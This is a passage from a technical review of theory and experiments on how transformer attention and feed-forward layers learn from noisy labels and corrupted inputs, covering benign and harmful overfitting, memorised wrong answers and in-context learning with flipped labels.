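$$f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{l}\sum_{t} s_{lt}\,\gamma_t \qquad \gamma_t = x_t^\top W_V w_O$$

Here $s_{lt}$ is the attention weight on token $t$ when token $l$ is the query. The query, key and value matrices start with small random entries and change during training, while the output vector $w_O$ stays fixed. The token scores $\gamma_t$ can also change because the value matrix $W_V$ is trained.

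In the two main theorems, the test loss again depends on the product $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$. Gradient descent makes the training loss as small as desired in both theorems, but the test loss is nearly zero if the product is above some constant and stays at 0.1 or more if it is below some constant.

The reason lies in the first steps of training. All attention weights are then close to $1/T$, and the token scores change before the attention does. As in the single-head model, the signal's score gains from many examples and a noise token's score from only one. If $\ell$ is the length of the loud noise token, the update equations give

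$$\frac{\text{growth of the signal token's score}}{\text{growth of the loud noise token's score}} \approx \frac{n}{2}\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\ell}\right)^2$$

Attention then moves towards whichever token is ahead, and the feedback loop between attention and values that Agarwal and colleagues described increases that token's lead. Jiang and colleagues tracked both outcomes in simulations with four tokens. The growth ratios below come from putting their settings into the formula.

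| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 16 | 10 |
| Length of the signal vector | 25 | 15 |
| Typical length of the loud noise token | 45 | 45 |
| Growth of signal score relative to noise score | 2.4 | 0.55 |
| Token that gains attention | signal | loud noise |

In the second run, every label is correct and every input contains the signal token. The head still shifts its attention to the noise token, because with ten examples it is quicker to memorise ten strong noise tokens than to learn two weak signals. The training loss would not reveal this shift. Once the head stops attending to the signal token, the value matrix gets almost no gradient from that token, so the signal's score stays near zero for the rest of the training period that the proof covers.

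This is one proved way for attention to learn a harmful selection rule from clean examples. Shortcuts are another, but they recur across examples, while each noise token here identifies only one example.

The main simulation used 16 tokens and between 2 and 20 examples. The boundary between low and high test loss roughly followed $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2 = 1000$. This is far above the 2.1 that Magen and colleagues measured, mostly because Jiang and colleagues calculate the SNR from the quiet noise tokens, and the loud one is 20 times as long. Using the loud token instead puts their boundary at $1000/400 = 2.5$, close to the value of 2 at which the signal and noise scores grow equally fast. The exact position depends on the threshold for a low test loss (0.2 here), so the agreement shouldn't be given too much weight.

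Jiang and colleagues call their condition sharp, which is true of how the number of examples trades off against the SNR, but not of the constants. If the noise doubles in length, four times as many examples make up for it. For 16 tokens, however, one step of the benign proof requires $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be above about 6 million, while one step of the harmful proof requires it to be at most 4. The simulated boundary lies between these values. The theorems also require very high dimensions. For 20 examples, a target loss of 0.01 and an SNR of 1, $d$ would have to be on the order of 16 trillion, even ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas the simulation used 1,024. The simulations are therefore evidence that the mechanism extends well beyond the conditions of the proof, but they do not test the theorem.

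### What the head reads in new images

Both theorems establish slightly less about attention than they first seem to. In the benign case, attention on the signal token approaches 1 in the training images. In a new image, the noise tokens are unfamiliar and the head has not learned to ignore them. The proof guarantees only that when the signal token is the query, its attention weight on itself is at least $1/(2T)$. With 16 tokens that is about 3%, half its share under uniform attention. The prediction is still right because, as in Magen and colleagues' single head, unfamiliar noise has a small token score.

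The harmful theorem concerns the loss and does not directly bound the number of wrong predictions. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.69, and one that classifies every new image correctly with moderate confidence can have a loss of 0.1. The proof shows that for at least half of new inputs, the output in favour of the right class is at most 0.5. The lower bound of Magen and colleagues is stronger in this respect because it applies directly to wrong predictions.

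Jiang and colleagues also trained a somewhat larger model on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, after adding random noise to a border four pixels wide. The model had two attention layers with four heads each, followed by a feed-forward network. Test loss fell as the number of images rose from 3,000 to 8,400 and as the digits became stronger relative to the border noise. This fits the theory, but many other accounts of learning would predict it too. Because the MNIST results concern the loss, they don't show whether the heads attended to the border.

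Adversarial training changes each training input slightly, in whatever way makes the current model's prediction worst, and trains the model on the altered inputs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed this for almost the same model, with correct labels and a fixed $w_O$. If the changes are small compared with the signal vector (by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the query dimension), attention learns the signal much as it would without them. Larger changes, up to roughly the length of the signal vector, cancel the signal's advantage in the attention scores, and the weights stay near $1/T$ throughout training. The head then learns no selection rule, and the model behaves like a linear classifier that averages the patches. It can still overfit benignly, but for a target training loss of $\epsilon$ the theorem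 requires $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be of order $1/\epsilon$, and training takes $T$ times as long. Once the changes are as long as the signal vector, any classifier gets at least a quarter of the altered inputs wrong.

### Adding flipped labels

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, added flipped labels to a similar model with two tokens per input, one signal and one noise. They also dropped the requirement that noise be perpendicular to the signal. Since either token can read either token, each input has four attention weights:

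| Attention weight | Token that reads | Token that it reads |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{11}$ | signal | signal |
| $S_{12}$ | signal | noise |
| $S_{21}$ | noise | signal |
| $S_{22}$ | noise | noise |

The two weights of each reading token sum to one. In the output, the signal's token score is multiplied by $S_{11} + S_{21}$ and the noise's by $S_{12} + S_{22}$. All four weights start near 0.5, so both sums start near 1. If $S_{11}$ rises to 0.9 and $S_{21}$ to 0.7, the signal's score is multiplied by 1.6 and the noise's by 0.4. Because each reading token has its own pair of weights, a head can give the signal a large weight for one reading token and a small weight for the other. A model with a single learned query cannot represent this difference.

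Zhang and colleagues divide training into three stages, as Jiang and colleagues did, and bound the test error or the test loss in each:

| Stage | $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ above a constant | $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ below a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initialisation: error at most $\eta$ plus a constant | Initialisation: error at most $\eta$ plus a constant |
| 2 | Signal learning: error at most $\eta$ plus a shrinking term | Noise learning: upper bound on the loss rises with time |
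| 3 | Convergence: error bound approaches $\eta$, training loss becomes small | Divergence: loss stays above a constant, training loss becomes small |

In the signal-learning stage, the bound after $k$ further steps has roughly the form

$$\text{test error} \le \eta + \exp\left(c - C\,k^4\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\right)$$

where $C$ increases with the learning rate and the length of the signal vector. The bound cannot fall below $\eta$ because the test labels include flipped ones too. The third stage has a bound of the same kind, with different constants.

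The bounds for the harmful case are less informative. An upper bound that rises during noise learning is compatible with a loss that doesn't rise. "Divergence" is also a misleading name, since the theorem establishes a fixed lower bound rather than a loss that grows without limit. That lower bound is 0.48 with no flipped labels and approaches 0.72 as the flip rate approaches one half. Much of this increase comes from noise in the test labels. At a flip rate of 0.2 the bound is 0.58, but even optimal predictions based on the true class and the flip rate would have a loss of 0.50 on such labels. Bad learning must therefore account for only 0.08, compared with 0.48 when all labels are correct.

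A more basic problem is that the paper defines the signal token by the observed label, not the true one. If an example's label flipped from positive to negative, its signal would also become negative, and the label would no longer contradict the input. In the error bounds, flipped labels do contradict their inputs, so the definition may contain a slip. But the question is what a head does when the label and the signal disagree, so this theorem deserves less weight than the single-head results of Magen and colleagues or Sakamoto and Sato.

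The simulations used flip rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and averaged results over 20 runs. With a strong signal, attention started out favouring neither token, shifted quickly to the signal token and then levelled off. With a weak signal, it drifted to the noise token. Higher flip rates led to higher final test loss, and at a flip rate of 0.1, attention to the signal was weaker.

The runs at the two lowest flip rates barely test the effect of wrong labels. These experiments used at most 20 training examples, so about 98% of the training sets would contain no flipped labels at a rate of 0.001, and about 82% would contain none at 0.01. The informative comparison is between these runs and those at 0.1 and 0.2.

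The weaker attention at a flip rate of 0.1 also has two possible explanations. Wrong labels may have made the head worse at finding the signal in all examples, or the head may have attended to noise in the mislabelled examples and to the signal in the rest. If it gave the signal a weight of 0.95 in clean examples and 0.05 in mislabelled ones, the average would be 0.86, even though its attention in clean examples had not changed. Only the first explanation would mean that the head is worse at finding the signal in new inputs. Separate averages for clean and mislabelled examples would distinguish the two, but Zhang and colleagues describe a single signal weight for each flip rate.

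They are also inconsistent about whether wrong labels move the boundary between benign and harmful overfitting. They first describe the boundary as independent of the flip rate, then report that a higher flip rate increases the constant $C$ in $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2 = C$. The second version is more plausible because it agrees with the rough calculation for the single head, in which the threshold rises from 2 to 2.5 as the flip rate goes from 0 to 0.2. Such a small shift would be easy to miss on a map of test losses covering a hundredfold range of signal strengths.

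### Attention learns after the output layer

Several of these proofs keep some part of the output fixed. Whether that is fair depends on which part of the model learns first. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies this order directly. The model must decide whether a string of symbols contains a particular symbol, and it has to discover which symbol that is. It has one attention score and one output weight for each symbol. The ideal solution attends to the target symbol wherever it occurs and gives only that symbol a large output weight.

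When both parts were trained together with 50 symbols, the target symbol's output weight rose above the others before its attention weight did. The attention weight began to stand out around step 31 and was nearly saturated by step 127. The gradient derived earlier, $s_t(\gamma_t - f)$, explains the delay, because attention cannot learn to favour the target until the token scores contain some information about it.

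Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that the order of training can be essential. If the output layer is chosen without knowledge of the target, the model will fail on some targets however well attention is trained afterwards. Fixed attention fails in the same way, and so does a single attention step from uniform attention followed by full training of the output layer. Training succeeds with one step on the output layer, then one large step on attention, then further training of the output layer. In their experiments on this task, training only attention gave an accuracy of 0.50 (no better than guessing), taking the attention step first gave 0.76, and one output step followed by one attention step was enough to reach 1.00.

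The three-step order matched ordinary joint training on five of six tasks. On the sixth, where the string must contain two particular symbols, it reached 0.93, compared with 0.99 for joint training and 0.94 for training attention alone. The model for this task had four heads with random output weights. Some of these heads may have favoured a target symbol by chance, which would have given attention a useful training signal from the start. Large transformers have many more heads, so the lag may matter less in them.

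Which weights stay fixed matters for the proofs about bad data. Jiang and colleagues fix $w_O$, but the token scores depend on the product $W_V w_O$, which training can turn in any direction by changing $W_V$. Han and Ghoshdastidar call this product the output layer, so in their sense Jiang and colleagues do train it. The first stage in Jiang and colleagues' proof shows the same lag, with token scores separating while attention is still uniform. Fixing $w_O$ is probably a harmless simplification. The same applies to Zhang and colleagues, who call their linear layer learnable but give update rules only for the query, key and value matrices.

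Sakamoto and Sato fix the token scores, as if the first gradient step on the output had already gone well. They justify this with a gradient step averaged over the whole data distribution, which cancels out the noise tokens. A step on $n$ actual examples leaves them in. If $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large, the signal's score is still higher than the noise scores, and the simplification is reasonable. If it is small, the noise scores are higher, so fixing the scores removes the route to harmful overfitting in the cases where it matters most.

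This argument combines results from quite different settings. Han and Ghoshdastidar use correct labels and a finite alphabet, and their guarantee for finite training sets needs more examples than there are symbols. Every symbol recurs many times, so none can identify a single example. Nobody has yet proved what happens to the lag when some labels are wrong and the model can also memorise unique tokens.

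### Training the value and output weights too

Jiang and colleagues prove that a weak signal can still lead to a harmful rule when the value weights are trained. Their proof follows gradient descent, which Magen and colleagues did not do in their lower bound for a trainable output vector.

Attention can also learn a useful rule in a model whose output weights are fully trained. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, study correctly labelled data in which positive inputs contain a weak signal in a few randomly placed tokens and negative inputs are pure noise. They prove that two gradient updates are enough to turn the query vector partly towards the signal, after which they optimise the output weights completely. This is compatible with the result of Han and Ghoshdastidar, who rule out a single attention step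 on a different task. Barnfield, Cui and Lu let the number of examples grow in proportion to the dimension, whereas the other two-layer proofs unrealistically require the dimension to be vastly larger than the number of examples.

Sakamoto and Sato's finding of benign overfitting after a long delay may be less general, because their proof uses fixed token scores. Jiang and colleagues train the value matrix, and with weak signals, the signal's score is still close to zero when the training loss reaches its target. Their theorem covers training only up to that point, so it doesn't rule out a recovery after exponentially longer training. No proof or simulation in these papers shows such a recovery with a trained value matrix.

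The selective pattern that makes wrong labels harmless, in which the head attends to the signal in clean examples and to noise in mislabelled ones, has been proved only for a single head. For two-layer models, Zhang and colleagues' theorems bound the test error and the loss but not the attention weights in mislabelled examples. The weaker attention at a flip rate of 0.1 is a simulation result. Evidence about models with a trained feed-forward layer also comes only from experiments, such as the MNIST runs and Sakamoto and Sato's full-layer simulations.

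## Experiments with small transformers on corrupted synthetic tasks

Experiments can include the trained feed-forward layer that the proofs leave out. On tasks simple enough to generate from a formula, researchers know exactly which tokens are wrong, and they can switch off parts of the trained model to find out which parts learned the errors. Which parts learn them depends largely on whether the same error recurs.

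### An error that recurs in every sequence

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 256 characters. One character serves as a trigger. For each sequence, the data generator picks one of 65 characters as the correct answer, which should follow the trigger wherever it appears. With probability $\alpha$, the generator writes a fixed generic token there instead. The other characters follow the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's plays. Every sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next token, which is again the generic token with probability $\alpha$.

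In the main experiment $\alpha$ was 0.5, so half of all training targets were wrong, always in the same way. The correct answer changes from sequence to sequence, so the model can find it only by looking at what followed the marker earlier, which requires an induction head. The generic token is the same in every sequence, so the model can predict it from the marker alone.

The trained model gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5, as it should on such data. When Chen and colleagues deleted the second feed-forward layer without retraining the model, the probability of the correct answer rose to about 0.98. The rest of the model had learned the correct answer almost perfectly, and the deleted layer had been adding the generic token.

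The errors also made attention more selective. In a model trained only on clean sequences, the second attention layer attended to every token that followed a marker, including the generic token if it appeared there. After further training on corrupted sequences, the same layer attended only to the correct answers. A model trained on corrupted data from the start also learned this rule. The first attention layer gives each position information about the token before it. The second layer then gives a high attention score to positions after a marker, but a lower one if the position holds the generic token.

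The generic token was stored in a feed-forward layer each time, but which layer depended on the architecture. Deleting the first feed-forward layer instead of the second made the model predict the generic token with high probability. In a variant whose second feed-forward layer was a single linear map, deleting either layer helped, and deleting the first helped more.

### Why the feed-forward layer learns it first

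The model learned the error before the task. Within about five steps it predicted the generic token with probability close to 1, and the induction head formed only later. Chen and colleagues explain this by analysing the first gradient step of a simplified model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer side by side. All its trainable weights start at zero.

At the start of training, the model gives each of the 66 tokens a probability of $1/66 \approx 0.015$. The generic token is the target in half of the sequences, so the gradient raises its output at a rate of $0.5 - 0.015 = 0.485$. Each of the 65 characters is the target in only $0.5/65 = 0.0077$ of the sequences, which is less than 0.015, so the first step slightly lowers the output of every possible correct answer.

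The feed-forward layer at the last position always receives the same input, the marker, and the whole push towards the generic token goes into one association. The attention layer starts with uniform weights and receives an average over the entire sequence, in which each token makes up only about 1/65. With a learning rate of $\lambda$ for both layers and $N$ ordinary characters, one step raises the generic token's lead over the other tokens by about

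$$\lambda\,\alpha \;\text{ through the feed-forward layer} \qquad \frac{\lambda\,\alpha}{N} \;\text{ through attention}$$

Making the attention layer's learning rate 65 times as high would make up for the difference in size, but it would also magnify the random variation between sequences. The theorem therefore requires a number of training sequences proportional to $N$ for attention to learn the generic token reliably, and a number that grows only with the logarithm of $N$ for the feed-forward layer.

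A second theorem covers the next stage, in which attention starts to avoid the generic token. While the feed-forward layer is still below its target of 0.5, some of the gradient continues to favour the generic token. By then the value matrix has learned a small push towards the generic token from every token in the context, and the strength of each push is roughly proportional to how often the context token occurs. In the data for the theorem, the generic token occurs only $\alpha$ times as often as an ordinary character, so its push towards itself is weaker than average. It therefore loses attention, as a token with a below-average score does in the formula $s_t(\gamma_t - f)$.

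This argument depends on how often the generic token happens to appear. Chen and colleagues point out that it would give the opposite result if the generic token were more common than the others, and generic words in real English, such as "the", are very common. The experiment in which a clean model continued training on corrupted data suggests a more robust explanation, though nobody has proved it. Once the feed-forward layer supplies the generic token, attending to that token provides no information about which character is correct, whereas attending to the correct character does.

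### Without a feed-forward layer

In the single-head proofs, attention fits wrong labels by selecting different tokens, but an attention layer can also store an error in its value matrix.

Any matrix is a sum of simple maps, each of which takes one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. Rank truncation keeps the strongest maps and deletes the rest. Chen and colleagues analysed a single matrix that receives the vector of the correct answer and has to predict the next token, which is the generic one with probability $\alpha$. Suppose there are two possible answers. The generic token is equally likely after both, so the matrix can predict it with one map that gives the same output for both, but it needs a second map to tell the answers apart.

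For $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4, the second map provably ends up stronger. After long training, the full matrix still predicts the generic token with probability $\alpha$. Keeping only the stronger map removes the noise, which lies in a single direction of the matrix, so the probability of the generic token shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the training time.

Results from the actual two-layer network without feed-forward layers support this only weakly. Keeping 5% of the rank of one part of the first layer's value matrix slightly improved the network's predictions, but keeping only 1% ruined them. Deleting a whole feed-forward layer had worked much better. So when attention layers have to store both the error and the task, the two seem harder to separate than the theorem suggests.

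### Wrong answers that occur only once

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tests label errors that have nothing in common with each other. Its first task is four-digit addition with 40,000 training examples, 5% of which have a random wrong sum. Every digit of the wrong sum differs from the correct one, so a model cannot produce it by adding some digits correctly. For example, 3012 + 2473 might be labelled 7143 instead of 5485.

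The second task consists of questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text also includes the separate facts that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. A model that answers by reasoning has to find Drew first, and Du and colleagues call this intermediate person the bridge entity. Again, 5% of the training answers name a random person, and a model can memorise these answers without finding Drew.

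The experiments used a four-layer transformer for the additions and an eight-layer one for the questions. Both models eventually fitted nearly all their training labels, including the wrong ones, but still answered almost all new examples correctly, so the overfitting was benign.

The models first learned the correct answers even to the mislabelled examples. By step 4,000, the addition model gave the correct sum for nearly all of them, although it had never seen those sums as labels. It started to switch to the wrong sums only after step 5,000. Magen and colleagues observed the same order in a single attention head with a strong signal. In the recall task, the model learned the error first. The difference makes sense, since an error that occurs in half of all sequences is the easiest pattern in the data to learn, and an error that occurs once is the hardest.

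After memorisation, the model still computed the correct sum but then overwrote it with the wrong label. Du and colleagues applied the model's final output step to the vectors of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which first digit each layer would predict. One layer before the end, the prediction was the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled examples and the wrong label's digit for about 10%. At the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

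In the question task, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors) identified the correct person in over 30% of mislabelled examples at one middle layer, compared with 5% by chance. This is weaker evidence, because information that a probe can find may not affect the model's output.

### How memorised answers depend on the correct computation

To test this, Du and colleagues removed information about the bridge entity from the question model's vectors. They trained probes to identify the entity in a layer's vectors, deleted the directions that the probes used, and repeated this until the probes' accuracy fell below 10%. They then let the model continue from the altered vectors. As a control, they deleted a random direction instead. Removing the bridge entity reduced the probability of correct answers to new questions most, as expected, but it also made the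 memorised wrong answers much less likely, especially when done at layer 2. So the model used the bridge entity to retrieve even wrong answers that were unrelated to it.

This happens because the model already computes the bridge entity for every question by the time memorisation begins, and gradient descent uses whatever information is available. "Drew" helps to distinguish one question from another just as "Adam" does, so memorising the wrong answer doesn't require a separate route from the words of the question.

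The attention heads fit this account. In the question model, Du and colleagues identified one head that attends to the first person, two that attend to the first relation ("mentor") and one that attends to the second ("crush"). They disabled heads by forcing every token to attend only to itself. Disabling the head for the first person, the head for the second relation, or both heads for the first relation together severely impaired correct answers but impaired memorised ones less.

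In the addition model, two of the important first-layer heads attend to the leading digits of both numbers, and two attend to the second digits. The experiments concern the first digit of the sum, which depends mainly on the leading digits. The second digits affect it mostly through a carry.

| Heads disabled | Effect on correct first digits | Effect on memorised first digits |
|---|---|---|
| Those that attend to the leading digits | large | moderate |
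| Those that attend to the second digits | small | moderate |

A memorised answer therefore relies on both pairs of heads about equally. This is expected if the model has to recognise a particular example, because thousands of training examples share the same leading digits. The information that identifies the example is spread across tokens, and no single head captures all of it. Each example is unique only in its combination of digits, so it has no equivalent of the noise token in the single-head proofs, which occurs in only one example.

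### Which component carries the wrong answer

For the addition task, Du and colleagues traced the last step to individual neurons in the higher feed-forward layers. They compared the finished model with an earlier version that still gave correct answers to the mislabelled examples. In both versions, one neuron is active when the sum lies between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. One training example gave the sum of 3536 and 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. For this example, the neuron's activation dropped from 2.07 in the earlier model to 0.18 in the finished one, while its overall pattern stayed largely the same. Du and colleagues call such exceptions outlier heuristics.

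In the higher layers, replacing the activations of a whole feed-forward layer with those from the earlier model removed much of the model's ability to produce the memorised answers but hardly affected new examples. The model stores the wrong answers as many small exceptions in neurons that otherwise do ordinary addition. The overfitting is benign because new sums rarely trigger these exceptions.

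This experiment doesn't rule out a change in attention, such as some heads learning to read the second digits more strongly during memorisation. A feed-forward layer computes its activations from what attention has gathered, so replacing those activations also removes the effect of any new selection rule in the layers below. Du and colleagues did not compare the attention weights of the two versions, or put the earlier model's attention into the finished one. They showed that the higher feed-forward layers produce the wrong digit and that attention supplies the information those layers need.

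Results were similar when 2% or 10% of the labels were wrong. Width mattered for memorisation. An eight-layer addition model with vectors half as long could not fit all the wrong labels, even though it had twice as many layers.

### Damaged inputs with correct labels

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Trapped by Simplicity* that damaged inputs can teach a model the wrong function, even when the labels are correct and the model has no wrong answers to memorize. In their setup, a fixed rule computes the label from a random string of zeros and ones, and then each bit of the string flips with probability $p$. The model trains on the damaged strings and is tested on undamaged ones.

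Transformers learned some rules better than LSTMs, an older type of network without attention that reads its input in order. One rule was to output the majority value of a small, odd number of relevant bits, such as 5 out of 40. With 2,000 training examples, the median of 300 transformer runs beat the best of 300 LSTM runs. Another rule was parity, which is whether the number of ones among the relevant bits is odd. Many runs failed on parity with 4 relevant bits out of 20, but transformers recovered the rule more often than LSTMs did.

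Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 random rules, each depending on 5 to 7 out of 10 bits. Small transformers trained on corrupted strings usually learned something other than the intended rule, even though they hardly overfitted and their accuracy on new corrupted strings was close to the best possible. The usual check, accuracy on held-out data of the same kind, would therefore not have revealed the problem.

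The main reason is that the best rule for damaged inputs can differ from the true rule. Take the majority of four bits, with a tie counting as 1, and a bit-error rate of 0.32, which is one of the cases they tested. For each number of ones in the damaged input, one can calculate how likely it is that the original had at least two:

| Ones among the four damaged bits | Chance that the true label is 1 | Best guess | Correct label if the input is undamaged |
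|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

The best guess for damaged inputs is 1 whenever at least one bit is 1. This rule is wrong for 4 of the 16 possible patterns when inputs are undamaged, but a model that minimises its training loss perfectly will still learn it. Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because their true rules are also the best rules for damaged inputs at any bit-error rate below one half.

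A second reason, from Peters and colleagues, is that transformers tend to learn simple functions. They measure simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of single-bit changes that would alter the output. For a random rule on many bits, half of all single-bit changes alter the label. For the best rule on damaged inputs, their formula gives about 43% at a bit-error rate of 0.1 and 24% at 0.3. Damage therefore usually makes the best available rule simpler than the true one, and a preference for simple functions also favours the simpler rule.

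In the experiments with random rules, it is hard to tell whether transformers choose the simpler rule because they have a bias towards simplicity or because that rule has a lower error on damaged inputs. Any successful learner would choose a rule with a clearly lower error. Peters and colleagues therefore searched for a rule where the two errors are almost equal. Their rule outputs 1 only when exactly three or four of eight bits are 1, and at a bit-error rate of 0.2 a simpler, much less sensitive rule has almost the same error. Transformers converged on the simpler rule. LSTMs also failed to learn the true rule, but because they memorised the training data. When Peters and colleagues changed the loss to penalise low sensitivity, transformers could learn the true rule, though only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. The penalty did not help with the majority of four bits, where the wrong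 rule has a clearly lower error on damaged inputs.

This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity can decide between rules that fit the data almost equally well. For most of the failures on random rules, though, the shift in the best rule is probably the more important cause. That shift requires heavy corruption. Below a bit-error rate of about 0.1, the best rule was usually still the true one, and for the majority of four bits the best rule changes only at about 0.27. The bit errors were independent, and Peters and colleagues note that strongly correlated errors could make the best rule more sensitive instead of less.

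These experiments report behaviour, not attention weights, so the results don't establish that attention selected the wrong bits. In the example with four bits, the true rule and the best guess depend on the same four bits out of 30, so a head could select exactly the right tokens while the model combined them wrongly.

### Wrong labels inside the prompt

A transformer's input can also contain wrong labels. In in-context learning, the prompt contains labelled examples of a new task followed by an unlabelled query, and the model must infer the task without changing its weights. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, trained transformers without feed-forward layers on such prompts. Each prompt contained 64 points in seven dimensions, divided into three classes by a rule that changed with every prompt.

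To make the learned weights readable, they randomly reordered the coordinates and the class names inside every layer during training. The resulting model made almost the same predictions as an ordinary one, and two numbers per matrix were enough to describe its weights fairly accurately. In each layer, the attention weight between two examples grows with the similarity of their features and with the agreement of their labels:

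$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(a\,XX^\top + b\,YY^\top\right)$$

Here $X$ holds the features and $Y$ the labels, centred so that they average to zero across classes. The layer moves each example's features and label towards the average of the examples it attends to. Over several layers, this pulls the classes apart and draws the query towards one of them.

Lutz and colleagues then trained models on prompts in which each label had a 30% chance of being replaced by one of the other two classes. The models learned the same weight structure and were about as accurate as standard classifiers. They attribute this to averaging, which cancels the errors. If the classes are equally common, about 70% of the examples labelled as class 1 belong to it and 15% come from each of the others, so their average still points mostly towards class 1.

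The comparison with the clean case rests on plots of the weight matrices, which show the same pattern of blocks, but the values of $a$ and $b$ within that pattern could still have changed. One would expect a model trained on unreliable labels to give label agreement less weight relative to feature similarity. That would be a real change in the selection rule, and the published comparison does not settle whether it happened. The errors were also spread evenly over the wrong classes. If they had all relabelled class 1 as class 2, they would have shifted the average instead of cancelling.

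Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, asked whether a model can fit the flipped labels in a prompt and still classify the query correctly. Their model is much simpler than a transformer and has no softmax. It averages the $N$ examples in the prompt, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$, and compares the result with the query through one learned matrix $W$:

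$$\hat y = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} W\, x_{\text{query}}$$

Each point is a signal vector of length $R$, with the sign of its class, plus random noise in $d$ dimensions. In one run with 20 examples, $d = 1500$ and $R = 8.97$, both the labels in the prompt and the query's label were flipped at a rate of 0.2. The model matched 99% of the prompt labels and 80% of the query labels, the most it could achieve with a fifth of the query labels flipped.

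Assuming that $W$ treats all directions alike, a short calculation shows how the model can reproduce a wrong label from its prompt and still classify new queries correctly. When the model classifies a mislabelled example from its own prompt, that example is part of the average and contributes its squared length divided by 20, or about 79, towards its wrong label. The other 19 examples together contribute about 46 towards the true class, so the model predicts the wrong label. A new query is not part of the average and gets about 48 towards the true class. As in the single-head proofs, a long noise vector lets an example determine its own predicted label without affecting the predictions for others. With the signal reduced to $R = 1.35$, accuracy on queries fell to about 50%.

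Chandrupatla and colleagues also flipped only the labels in the prompt and found benign overfitting in nearly every configuration, even at a flip rate of 0.4. That result is doubtful. With 20 examples and a flip rate of 0.4, more than half of the labels are wrong in about 13% of prompts, and those prompts point to the opposite rule. Counting ties, no method could classify more than about 81% of queries correctly. Training accuracy fell at this flip rate, but the reported accuracy on new prompts apparently did not, which suggests that the new prompts contained few or no flipped labels.

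### Why errors end up in different places

| Corruption | Does the error recur? | Where its effect appears | Evidence for the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic token after a marker | in about half of all sequences | a feed-forward layer, or the value matrix if there is none | deleting or truncating the component |
| Random wrong sums | no | neurons in higher feed-forward layers, with input from many heads | replacing activations, disabling heads |
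| Flipped input bits | at random positions | the function the model learns as a whole | predictions only |
| Wrong labels in the prompt | no, each prompt is new | the average computed for that prompt | weight plots, or the model's formula |

The two kinds of wrong target differ in how much of the input the model needs to reproduce them. The feed-forward layer absorbs the error in both cases. It can produce the generic token from the information at one position, without relying on attention. To reproduce a wrong sum, the model has to recognise the example from several digits, so attention must bring those digits together before a feed-forward layer can respond to the combination.

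Deleting one layer removed the generic token almost completely and left the correct answer intact. The memorised sums cannot be removed this way because they share heads, intermediate results and neurons with correct addition. Du and colleagues could undo them only by using activations from an earlier version of the model.

Wrong labels in a prompt do not permanently change the model, because its weights stay fixed while it processes the prompt. Only repeated training on such prompts could change the selection rule, and because every training prompt in these experiments was new, there was nothing specific to memorise.

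The comparison across studies is less secure than it looks in the table. Corruption affected half of the targets in the recall task but 5% in the addition task. The studies also used different tasks, model depths and interventions. None of these papers includes a direct test, which would train one architecture on one task twice, once with a recurring wrong answer and once with the same number of random wrong answers, and apply the same interventions to both models.

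### From small tasks to language models

Chen and colleagues looked for the same division of labour in Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from many stages of training. Given "Madrid is located in", the version with about a billion parameters gave "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" 0.08. After they truncated one feed-forward matrix in the last layer to about 1% of its rank, "the" fell to 0.03 and "Spain" rose to 0.30. They also used 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Truncating a feed-forward matrix in a middle layer raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3.

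The order of learning also matched. Pythia predicted "the" after prepositions from about the tenth training step and began to favour the correct name only after about 2,000 steps.

These results fit the small model, but "the" is not an error. It is a valid continuation in "Madrid is located in the north of Spain", so the check concerns common continuations more than corrupted data. Chen and colleagues also searched for the layer and amount of truncation that worked best on each task, which makes some improvement likely in any case. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, truncation raised the accuracy of the language model Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With the standard eight examples, all three models they tested did slightly worse, which suggests that truncation removed more than unwanted associations.

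To test a larger model, Du and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, which has about half a billion parameters, from scratch on their corrupted additions. The correct sum again appeared in the earlier layers, and the wrong label replaced it in the later ones. The finding is therefore less likely to be an artefact of a four-layer model, although the task was the same.

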